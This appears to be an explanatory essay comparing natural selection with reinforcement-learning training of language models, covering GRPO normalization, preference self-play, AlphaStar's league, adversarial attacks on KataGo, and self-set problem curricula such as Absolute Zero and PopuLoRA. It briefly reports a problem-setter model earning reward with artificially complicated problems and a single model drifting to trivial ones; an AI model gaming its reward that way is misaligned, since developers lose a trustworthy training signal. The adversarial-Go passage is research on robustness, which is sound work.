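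If each strategy instead gained 0.5 times its own share, the balance point would be 40% A, and it would be unstable. A would take over if its share started above 40%, and B would if A's share started below that, even though each individual would earn 1.5 if everyone used A and only 1.4 if everyone used B. So under positive frequency dependence, the outcome of a run can depend on its history, which it doesn't for A and B under a fixed reward.

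### Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from every answer's reward, which leaves the differences between answers unchanged. It looks frequency-dependent because a right answer earns a larger advantage when more of the group is wrong. If A always earns 1 and B always earns 0.9, a group that is 90% A has an average of 0.99, so A's advantage is 0.01 and B's is −0.09. At 10% A, the average is 0.91 and the advantages are 0.09 and −0.01, so the difference is still 0.1.

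The same thing happens with the moths. A dark moth's fitness is 14% above the average when half the moths are dark, but only 3% above it when 88% are. Its advantage shrinks because dark moths make up more of the population used to calculate the average. The share of light moths still falls at every step.

The original form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a fraction p of the answers is correct, the average reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so a correct answer has an advantage of

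(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

and a wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)), as Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives.

| Share correct | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −3 |

Training reinforces a correct answer nine times as strongly when it is rare as when it is common, but it always reinforces correct answers and penalizes wrong ones. A stable mixture would require wrong answers to do better than correct ones once correct answers became common enough, which never happens.

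Dividing by the standard deviation affects how much the model learns from each problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the update always points from the wrong answers towards the right ones. The division changes only the step's length, which becomes proportional to the standard deviation instead of its square. The multiplier rises from 0.11 to 0.33 when one answer in eight is correct, and from 0.25 to 0.5 when half are. Very hard and very easy problems therefore count for relatively more. Across 215,608 maths problems with known solve rates, they calculate that the share of the training signal from such problems rises from 13.9% to 24.7%.

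This reassuring result covers only rewards with two values. When rewards vary by degree, division can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a model samples two forecasts, 80% and 90%. The Brier score penalizes each forecast by the squared distance from what happened:

| Outcome | Penalty for saying 80% | Penalty for saying 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
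| Happens (80% of the time) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Does not happen (20%) | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The honest forecast has the lower expected penalty, 0.16 against 0.17. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any gap into +1 and −1. The 90% forecast gets +1 four times in five, so training favours overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports this kind of damage in a language model trained to forecast events. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme and its scores worsened, while its accuracy at picking the most likely outcome stayed about the same.

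Stable mixtures can also arise when developers penalize a model for moving away from its starting point, usually through the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Mroueh shows that the success rate then settles at a fixed value above the starting model's. For a model that starts at 10% correct, with a strong penalty (a coefficient of 1), his formula gives about 45%. The penalty works much like negative frequency dependence because it grows with an answer's probability, but it compares that probability with the starting model's and does not depend on how rival answers perform. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) pairs a closely related method, a bonus for randomness, with mutation, which keeps reintroducing types that selection removes.

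### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Some developers reward an answer for differing from the others in its group, usually to keep a model's outputs varied. The reward then depends on the answer's frequency, and subtracting the group average is no longer harmless. Suppose answers A and B now each lose 0.5 times the share of their groupmates that gave the same answer. In a group of two, a pair of As earns 0.5 each, and subtracting the average leaves both with zero, as it would without the penalty. A mixed pair earns 1 and 0.9, so A comes out ahead. The penalty therefore has no effect, and training drives A to 100%.

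Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, give the general rule. In a group of K answers, the expected update raises an answer's own reward plus α times its effect on its groupmates' total reward, where α = −1/(K − 1). Because α is negative, an answer gains by lowering the rewards of the others. Their formula puts the balance between A and B at these points:

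| Update | α | A settles at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizes the group's total reward | +1 | 55% |
| Ignores the effect on groupmates | 0 | 60% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | −1/7 | 62% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | −1/3 | 65% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | −1 | 100% |

They tested the rule on a nine-billion-parameter model that answered four-option questions with a single letter, so they could read its policy directly. The options had different fixed values, and answers earned a bonus for differing from others in their group. In all 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact prediction, the final probabilities differed from that prediction by at most 0.018 in total. With groups of two, GRPO put all the probability on the best option, however large the bonus was.

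Gao and colleagues compare this to spite in small populations, where harming a neighbour can benefit an individual because success is relative. The hen that led the coop by bullying her neighbours did the same thing. When an answer repeats others in its group, they all lose reward, and the subtraction cancels the loss. This part of the rivalry argument can therefore hold without rival sets of weights. However, the result here was repetition among answers that could affect one another only through the scoring rule, which is very different from a model trying to dominate others.

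### Training against the model's own answers

Other methods build the reward entirely from comparisons. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) start from a preference model that estimates how likely a random person is to prefer one answer to another. They look for a policy that no other policy beats on average in these comparisons. If two players both use this policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

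A mixture can win such a game when preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of raters, each with one strong preference and otherwise indifferent. Suppose one third prefer a detailed answer to a short one, one third an illustrated answer to a detailed one, and one third a short answer to an illustrated one. Each answer then wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and loses two thirds with the other, and the equilibrium uses all three equally. If one group becomes slightly smaller, the equilibrium shifts slightly, whereas a policy trained on a single score per answer would give only one answer.

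Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, introduced, trains a model in this way. One round goes as follows:

1. The current model samples several answers to each prompt.
2. A small preference model compares the answers in pairs and estimates how often each would win.
3. The program averages these results to get each answer's win rate against the current policy.
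4. Training adjusts the weights so that the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one comes close to η × (win rate − ½), where η sets the size of the change.
5. The updated model supplies the answers for the next round, and so becomes the new opponent.

Suppose the current policy gives the short answer 60% of the time and the others 20% each. The detailed answer beats the short one two thirds of the time, ties with itself, and beats the illustrated one a third of the time, for a win rate of 0.6 × ⅔ + 0.2 × ½ + 0.2 × ⅓ = 56.7%. With η set to 3, an ideal round gives:

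| Answer | Current share | Win rate | Multiplier | Next share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 60% | 50.0% | 1.00 | 59.5% |
| Detailed | 20% | 56.7% | 1.22 | 24.2% |
| Illustrated | 20% | 43.3% | 0.82 | 16.2% |

Training makes the illustrated answer less common here. If the detailed answer later reached 60%, with the other two at 20% each, the illustrated answer's win rate would be 56.7% and training would make it more common. There is still only one set of weights, but whether training favors an answer now depends on how common each answer is, which never happened with right-or-wrong rewards.

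Comparison alone does not produce a mixture, however. If one answer beats every other head to head, its win rate stays above 50% until it has taken over completely. SPPO raised a seven-billion-weight model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo by more than 11 points, to 28.5%. But Wu and colleagues' main results don't show whether circular preferences mattered, because a method like this should also help when raters agree on what is better. Munos and colleagues do point out that a group's preferences can be circular even when each member's are consistent.

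#### Cycling

When preferences are circular, the even mix of three answers still isn't an ESS. It earns exactly 50% against any rival policy, and the rival also earns 50% against itself, so the second condition fails. In the hawk-dove game, a disturbed population returns to its balance point, but here the detailed answer rises at the expense of the short one, then the illustrated one rises, then the short one again. With finite steps, each round of the ideal update also ends slightly further from the even mix. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) cites a proof that ESSs are stable under a common form of policy training in symmetric two-player games, so a policy trained on the hawk-dove game should settle near its balance point.

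Wu and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, SPPO's average policy over all rounds approaches the equilibrium. This guarantee is hard to use with a single lineage, because training keeps only the latest weights, which may be anywhere on the cycle. To use the average policy, developers would have to keep the earlier versions and choose among them at random.

Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, a method in which the model competes against a blend of itself and the starting model. The constant pull towards the starting model damps the cycling. They prove that, for a policy that stores a separate probability for each answer, the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty. In a summarization test, a larger language model compared plain self-play with a version that had a small share of the starting model in the blend, and preferred the latter's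 summaries 59% of the time. They ran the comparison to illustrate the method and did not tune each competitor, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the advantage would be in general.

The preference game also differs from the hawk-dove game in that one answer's win is always another's loss, so a policy's average win rate against itself is exactly 50% however good or bad its answers are. Competition can't lower the average reward, so a decline in quality wouldn't show up in it. If raters favoured answers that disparaged the alternatives, training would make disparagement common without raising the average score.

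#### Judges that learn from current outputs

Most training from human feedback uses a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. The scores stay fixed as long as developers leave the reward model unchanged. But Munos and colleagues show that the scores can depend on which answers were compared in the reward model's training data. When developers retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the updated language model's answers, the kinds of answers it tends to give affect its later rewards.

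Suppose raters prefer detailed answers to short ones, illustrated answers to detailed ones, and short answers to illustrated ones. A judge trained while short answers dominate would score detailed ones highest, and the model would move towards detailed answers for as long as that judge stayed in use. New comparisons would then mostly compare other answers with detailed ones, so the next judge would score illustrated answers highest, and the one after that short answers again. Settling is harder than in SPPO because the reward changes only when the judge is retrained, and by then the model can have moved entirely to one kind of answer. If a single scale captures the raters' preferences accurately, retraining doesn't change the ranking, so the cycle doesn't occur.

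## Self-play and leagues of opponents

In self-play, a model plays against, or solves problems set by, itself or another model in training. When a chess program plays a copy of itself, a trap wins only while the copy falls for it. Once the program learns to see the trap coming, its next copy can see it too, and the trap stops working. The rules of chess stay fixed, but, as in SPPO, the reward for a strategy depends on what the opponent has learned.

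Developers use self-play mainly because it supplies opponents of the right strength. A player rated 800 points above an opponent on the Elo scale used in chess wins about 99% of the time. Improving by another 10 points raises that win rate by only 0.05 percentage points, so a program learns almost nothing from playing such a weak opponent. Against an equal opponent, the same improvement adds 1.4 percentage points. A copy of the current program is always an equal opponent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues make this case for self-play in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) and also explain when self-play fails.

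### Going round in circles

Self-play assumes that a version that beats the latest version will also beat the earlier ones. This holds in transitive games, in which A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. It fails for circular preferences like those among short, detailed and illustrated answers, and in rock-paper-scissors, the example that *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses. Suppose a program always plays the same hand, and each round of training finds the hand that beats the previous version:

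| Version | Hand | Against the previous version | Against the version before that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rock | | |
| 2 | Paper | Wins | |
| 3 | Scissors | Wins | Loses |
| 4 | Rock | Wins | Loses |

Each version beats the one before it, but version 4 is the same as version 1. Someone who compared each version only with its predecessor would mistakenly see steady progress.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, a single rating for each player determines who wins. In the cyclic part, each player's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others. Their simplest cyclic game represents players as points on a disc. Each player beats those less than half a turn away in one direction and loses to those less than half a turn away in the other. A player therefore improves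 most against a copy of itself by moving at right angles to the line from the centre, so self-play carries it round the disc.

According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden, such as chess. In games that have hidden information, such as poker, or are not zero-sum, it may cycle instead.

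One remedy is to keep the old versions and train against all of them, a method called fictitious self-play. Against a pool with one rock, one paper and one scissors, every hand breaks even on average, so switching hands gains nothing. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of all versions approaches an equilibrium, as SPPO's average policy does. The old versions influence the reward, but no new branches start from them, so there is still a single lineage.

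### AlphaStar's league

Fictitious self-play wastes many games on opponents the program already beats. DeepMind addressed this problem when it built a program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build economies and armies in real time while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that the program was the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without any restrictions on the game.

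*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how AlphaStar learned to play. Each agent started as a network trained to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then trained at the same time for 44 days. During training, the program regularly added frozen copies of them to a "league" of opponents, which grew to almost 900 players.

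| Agents | Opponents | Restarts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 main agents, one for each of the game's races | The current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and old opponents that had become a problem again (15%) | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | The main agents | After every saved copy |
| 6 league exploiters | All past players | After a quarter of saved copies |

The main exploiters search for weaknesses in the main agents, and the league exploiters search for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Neither type has to be a good all-round player. Restarting an exploiter resets it to the network that imitates humans, so that it can find a different weakness.

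When an agent A plays past players, the matchmaking favours those it finds hard. It chooses opponent B with a probability proportional to

(1 − P(A beats B))^p

where a larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Suppose A beats three opponents 50%, 90% and 100% of the time. With p = 2, the first opponent gets 96% of the games, the second 4% and the third none. In a league of 900, a uniform draw would pick a rare but dangerous strategy only once in 900 games, and an agent could ignore it at little cost to its average.

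The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of human players, while imitation alone had ranked above 84%. Vinyals and colleagues then trained smaller leagues on one map and with one race to find out which parts mattered:

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Resistance of the whole league to exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

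A gap of 284 Elo points corresponds to winning about 84% of games, so the exploiters made a large difference.

Another comparison used only main agents and varied their opponents. Agents trained by pure self-play reached a rating of 1519, close to the 1540 of agents that split their games equally between self-play and hard past opponents. But their win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. The pure self-play agents had forgotten how to beat some earlier versions, and comparing only ratings would have missed most of this forgetting. Training only against past players prevented forgetting about as well as the mixture but produced much weaker agents, rated 1273 when the matchmaking favoured hard opponents and 1143 when it did not.

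In the full league, the hardest-to-exploit mixture of players consisted mostly of recent ones, which suggests that training wasn't simply cycling. The games against humans are weaker evidence about AlphaStar's weaknesses, because it played under anonymous accounts and its opponents had no chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play.

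The league has twelve lineages whose rewards depend on one another, but none can take another's place. A main agent that loses to an exploiter keeps its weights and learns from the defeat. An exploiter that restarts does so from the common ancestor, not from a copy of a stronger agent. The league therefore has changing rewards and a variety of strategies, but very little of the differential reproduction that natural selection requires. The poker program in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) comes slightly closer to natural selection. Its league has a fixed size, and the current agent replaces the lowest-rated member once its own rating is higher. However, the members compete only for places as opponents, since a single agent does all the learning.

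### The Go programs' blind spot

Go is a zero-sum game with no hidden information, so ideal self-play should end in a strategy that nobody can exploit. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and was trained only on its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

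The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo does not detect the threat in time. Human experts have learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

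The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, and KataGo beats those amateurs, which is the rock-paper-scissors pattern again. Earlier researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so a cycle involving a program as strong as KataGo was unexpected. The likely explanation is that self-play fixes the weaknesses that a copy of the program tends to exploit. A copy of KataGo has the same weakness as the original, so it is unlikely to build a position that would reveal it.

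Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had started a small share of its self-play games from positions that featured the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues tested the resulting networks and also put another version through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train. For the third repair they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The repaired KataGo networks stopped most of the attacks they had trained against, but newly trained adversaries beat all three programs:

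| Repair | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. But the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions, using variations of the ring that look much alike to a human.

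Changing the type of network didn't help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, though they can't rule out a more general limit of deep learning. They suggest training against a population of strategies but did not test it. Their nine-round defence had already added a second lineage as a learning opponent, and that one opponent was not enough. AlphaStar's results make a larger league worth trying, but they come from a different game, and nobody in that study trained a new adversary against the finished agents.

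### Language models that play games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to improve a language model's general reasoning. One set of weights played both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. After 400 training steps, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning had risen from 34.0% to 44.5%, although it had trained only on games. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average to only 39.7%.

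Models that had already had more training gained less. A Llama model that already followed instructions rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from bringing out abilities that other training would also have revealed.

Sharing the weights causes a problem because each game gives the same model both the winner's and the loser's reward. The player who moves first in noughts and crosses also has an advantage, so part of the reward depends on the seat rather than the play. Liu and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a running average of the reward, kept separately for each game and seat. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 100 steps, and its reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%.

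Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, a version of Google's Gemini. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. In self-play, its win rate against its version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 52%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of continued learning, but it is weak evidence by itself, since a program drifting slowly from rock to paper to scissors would also win slightly more than half its games against a recent version. The model's reasoning test scores are much better evidence that it wasn't just cycling.

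### Absolute Zero

Self-play can also supply problems instead of opponents. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, a single language model sets programming problems for itself and then solves them, with no human-written problems at all. A round works like this:

1. The model looks at some of its earlier problems and writes a new one, for example a short Python program and an input.
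2. Python runs the program twice. If it fails or gives two different outputs, the problem is rejected.
3. The model tries to solve each valid problem several times. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.
4. As solver, the model earns 1 for a correct answer. As problem-setter, it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.
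5. A single training step updates the weights for both roles.

The setter earns 0.875 if one of the solver's eight attempts succeeds, 0.5 if four succeed, and nothing if none or all succeed. The same problem therefore earns the setter less as the solver improves, which should push the setter towards harder problems.

Training without any human-written problems raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

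The weak point is that both roles share one set of weights. For any success rate above zero, the setter's reward and the solver's reward add up to 1, so whatever the model loses as a setter by making its problems easier, it gains as a solver. Training updates the two roles separately and doesn't maximize this sum. But because the sum is constant, a single model might drift towards easy problems without lowering its total reward.

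### PopuLoRA

In May 2026, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues reported this drift in *PopuLoRA* and tried to prevent it by replacing the single model with a population of four "teachers", which set problems, and four "students", which solve them. To save memory, each teacher and student is a small adapter, a set of extra weights that modifies the behaviour of a shared seven-billion-weight Qwen model. Training changes only the adapters.

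At each step, the program pairs every teacher with a student, favouring close matches. The teacher writes 72 problems, and the student makes eight attempts at each valid one. For each problem, the teacher earns 1 minus the student's success rate, but zero if no attempt succeeds and −1 if the problem is invalid. Every ten steps, the program removes the lowest-rated quarter of each group (one teacher and one student) and replaces them with altered or combined copies of the highest-rated ones.

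Unlike AlphaStar's league, this is a population in the full sense, because one adapter's descendants can replace another adapter. Fitness is also relative to the other group, because a teacher's rating depends on how good the students have become.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared the population of teachers and students with a single adapter that played both roles, as in Absolute Zero. The single adapter soon solved nearly all of its own problems, and the programs it wrote became shorter and simpler. By step 100, some of them only multiplied a number by three. In the population, the students' success rate fell as teachers found harder problems and rose again as students caught up. The teachers' programs became longer and more complex and kept covering new kinds of problems throughout the 200 steps.

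On tests that neither had trained on, the population's average was higher:

| Test | Single adapter | Population average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 69.3% | 70.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (recent contest programming) | 17.3% | 27.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 59.4% | 69.8% |
| OlympiadBench (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 33.9% |

These scores are better evidence than the training curves, because neither oscillation nor complexity proves that students are learning anything useful. Success rates would also oscillate if teachers and students were repeating the same cycle without improving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that over long runs a problem-setter can learn to earn reward with artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver.

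#### How much the population contributed

The comparison gave each adapter in the population as many training steps as the single adapter, so the population received eight times as many updates in total. Training the population took only 80 hours, compared with 61 for the single adapter on the same machine, because the adapters share most of their calculations. The single adapter might not have benefited much from eight times as much training, since its problems had become so trivial, but the experiment doesn't settle that. Even per adapter, the comparison favors the population, because an adapter that combines two parents inherits what both learned.

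Creus Castanyer and colleagues also ran a smaller, more revealing version of the experiment with one teacher and one student, which separates the roles but leaves no others to compete with. The scores below come from the paper's appendix and are for students, except in the first two rows. The appendix's figures for the single adapter differ somewhat from those in the main text, and the adapter's MATH-500 score has a spread of 6.1 points.

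| Training | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | Average of ten tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.3% | 55.0% | 38.8% |
| Single adapter in both roles | 16.5% | 65.5% | 42.3% |
| One teacher, one student | 17.3% | 73.8% | 45.4% |
| Four teachers, four students | 27.4% | 70.0% | 45.5% |
| Eight teachers, eight students (100 steps) | 20.9% | 66.6% | 42.5% |

The single pair avoided the collapse into trivial problems, matched the population of eight on average, and did better on MATH-500. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the roles was the main cause of the improvement. The larger population had a clear advantage on LiveCodeBench, where all eight adapters scored between 26.9% and 27.5%, while the single pair barely improved on the single adapter. The size of this advantage is puzzling. Perhaps one adapter acquired a useful change and its descendants took over, but a lucky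 change in how the adapters format their answers could produce the same pattern. The published spreads compare adapters within the population, so they don't show how much the result would vary between runs.

A single lineage can also do well without separate roles. Zhao and colleagues' original model, trained by updating all of its weights, scored 31.7% on LiveCodeBench and 72.6% on MATH-500, above the PopuLoRA averages, though the test set-ups differ and that model trained for longer. In Creus Castanyer and colleagues' own tests, their best student matched or beat Zhao and colleagues' model on most benchmarks, but they chose that student from several adapters after seeing the scores, which favours the population.

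### Other ways to prevent collapse

The 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes collapse as the default outcome of this kind of self-play when its safeguards fail, and populations as a structural way to prevent it. Some experiments suggest that simpler safeguards can keep a single model stable.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained one model to set programming problems and predict the programs' outputs. In some runs, Python checked the answers. In others, the reward for an answer was the share of the model's 16 attempts that gave that answer. This reward is a very pure form of positive frequency dependence. If ten attempts give 7 and six give 12, each 7 gets a reward of 0.625 and each 12 gets 0.375, regardless of which is correct.

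Whether the agreement reward worked depended on which problems entered training. When a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from 14% to 67% with the agreement reward and to 71% with checked answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% with either reward. With the agreement reward, the model's answers to the same problem almost always matched each other but were almost always wrong. With checked answers, programs with unpredictable outputs filled the training data, and the checks stopped being informative.

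Pu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in an artificial programming language in which every program has one definite output. There, checked answers kept the model at about its starting level without a filter, but the agreement reward still led to collapse. So a wrong answer can become popular even without bad programs, although filtering out bad programs prevents this.

The failure in PopuLoRA was different. Its single adapter set valid problems and solved them correctly, but the problems were trivial, so a filter for valid programs would have accepted them. Pu and colleagues' filter has the same limitation. Even in their stable runs, learning eventually levelled off because the model ran out of new problems to set.

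Separating the roles also doesn't guarantee a steady supply of new problems. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) examined R-Zero, a method in which a problem-setter and a solver develop from the same base model. The setter's problems stopped becoming more varied early in training, although the usual measures of vocabulary didn't show this. This may be partly because R-Zero relies on the solver's agreement with itself instead of an outside check.

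Sharing weights can even help. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), one model writes descriptions of optimization problems together with their mathematical formulations, then tries to reconstruct the formulations from the descriptions alone. Practice at either task helps with the other, so the paper presents the shared weights as a key advantage. PopuLoRA uses separate adapters for the two roles, so it loses this benefit but gains an independent measure of difficulty.

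Bailey and colleagues instead had a single model act as problem setter, solver and "guide", which scores each new problem on how natural it is and how relevant it is to a set of unsolved target problems. They tested this on formal proofs, which a computer can check. In fewer than 80 rounds, the guided model passed the highest success rate their best ordinary reinforcement learning could reach. After 200 rounds, this seven-billion-weight model solved more problems than a model almost a hundred times its size with four attempts per problem. The targets stayed fixed while the setter and solver changed, so the setter could no longer earn a high score just by making problems that were hard for the current solver.

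## How diversity is kept or lost

Suppose a model solves half its geometry problems with algebra and half by drawing extra lines. Two models that each use only one of these methods would together produce the same mixture, but the variety would be between the models rather than within one model's outputs.

A single model and a pair of models lose variety in different ways. All of the single model's answers come from the same weights, so a training step that favours algebra also makes drawing less likely in later answers. In the pair, training one model doesn't change the other's weights, so a method is lost only if the model that uses it changes or is removed. But a population can still lack variety, for example if it consists of two copies of the algebra model.

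### What keeps variety in nature, and what removes it

Selection often reduces variety, as it did when dark moths replaced light ones. Mutation keeps adding new types, but slowly. In the flask of 10,000 bacteria, a useful mutant appeared only about once in 1,000 generations.

Varied environments can maintain several types in a population. Suppose light moths leave four offspring and dark moths three in pale woods, while dark moths have the same advantage in sooty woods. Each kind of wood has room for half of the moths, and the adults mix freely before they breed. When light moths are very rare, they compete almost only with dark ones. Their share grows by a third in the pale woods and shrinks by a quarter in the sooty ones, an average gain of about 4% per generation. Rare dark moths gain just as much, so selection doesn't eliminate either colour.

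The moths benefit from being rare, as sons do when males are scarce and doves do when most of the population are hawks. Biologists use the term "balancing selection" for selection that keeps two or more types in a population.

Chance can remove variety even when selection doesn't, through a process called genetic drift. Suppose a wood holds four light and four dark moths with equal fitness, and each moth in the next generation takes its colour from a random parent. The next eight moths will include exactly four light ones only 27% of the time. If five are light, the following generation starts from five, and the number has no tendency to return to four. Eventually, all eight moths will be the same colour.

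Haploid individuals carry one copy of each gene. For two equally fit types in a haploid population of N, a standard approximation for the average number of generations until one type disappears is

T ≈ −2N [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

where p is one type's starting share. If each type starts at 50%, this comes to 2N ln 2, or about 1.39N.

| Population size | Generations until one type disappears |
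| --- | --- |
| 8 | 11 |
| 100 | 139 |
| 10,000 | 13,900 |

A population does not preserve variety by itself, especially if it is small. If eight models replaced one another at random, one of two equally good types would be gone after about 11 rounds, and copying only the winners can remove variety even faster. To keep both types for long, the population needs a steady supply of new variants or an advantage for rare ones.

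### Drift among right answers

A similar process occurs inside a single model. A right-or-wrong reward gives every right answer the same score, so two right answers to a problem resemble two equally fit types. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a model gets the same average reward whether it always gives the same right answer or spreads its probability over a hundred right answers.

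*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) shows that, under the replicator equation, GRPO leaves the ratio between two right answers unchanged on average. But each training step uses a finite sample. If a group happens to contain three copies of one right answer and one of another, the step favours the first. The paper derives the noise from this sampling and shows that it has the same mathematical form as genetic drift. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also compares it to genetic drift.

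The analysis gives different results for other training methods. With STaR, which trains a model on its own successful answers, the answer that starts out most probable comes to dominate, even if its lead is small. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, evens out the probabilities of the preferred ones.

Lochab and colleagues are more pessimistic about GRPO. Suppose a model gives right answer A 40% of the time, right answer B 20% and a wrong answer 40%. The average reward is 0.6, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.4. Under the replicator equation, both grow by the same proportion, so A stays twice as common as B. Ordinary gradient ascent changes the score that determines each probability by an amount proportional to p × advantage, which is 0.16 for A and 0.08 for B. With a step size of 1, the ratio of A to B rises from 2 to about 2.17, and the next step raises it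 again.

In a small artificial task where Lochab and colleagues could observe every probability, the right answer that started out most probable took over. When all the right answers started out equally probable, sampling noise gave one a lead, which training then amplified. A language model's answers share weights, so neither equation describes its training exactly, but neither protects rare right answers.

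When GRPO samples a group of eight answers to a problem, an answer with a 1% probability has only about an 8% chance of appearing, so most steps can't reinforce it. But GRPO makes no change when every answer in a group is right. As a model masters a problem, training on it therefore stops narrowing the range of right answers, and some variety may survive.

### Why likely answers gain more

Researchers call the narrowing of a model's outputs during fine-tuning diversity collapse. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces it to two biases. In the paper's simplified version of training, the program samples answers from the original model, gives a reward of 1 to the right answers it finds, and maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from that model.

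The first proposition describes a selection bias. If one right answer is at least as likely as another under the original model, training is at least as likely to increase its probability as the other's. The second proposition describes a reinforcement bias. If the program finds every right answer, each one gains probability in proportion to what it already had.

Suppose the original model gives right answer A 30% of the time, right answer B 3% and wrong answers 67%. Eight samples include A at least once 94% of the time, but B only 22% of the time. With a penalty coefficient of 1, training multiplies the weight of each rewarded answer by e, about 2.72, and rescales the total to 100%:

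| | A | B | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 30% | 3% | 67% |
| The samples include both A and B | 52% | 5.2% | 43% |
| The samples include only A | 54% | 2.0% | 44% |

When the program finds both answers, A gains 22 points and B only 2.2, but A remains ten times as common as B. Reinforcement bias alone therefore doesn't change the ratio between right answers. When the program misses B, A becomes 27 times as common as B, and B becomes less likely than before. In this model, the relative diversity of right answers falls because the program misses rare ones, and larger samples would reduce this loss.

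### Measuring the loss with repeated attempts

Most studies of diversity collapse compare two scores. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

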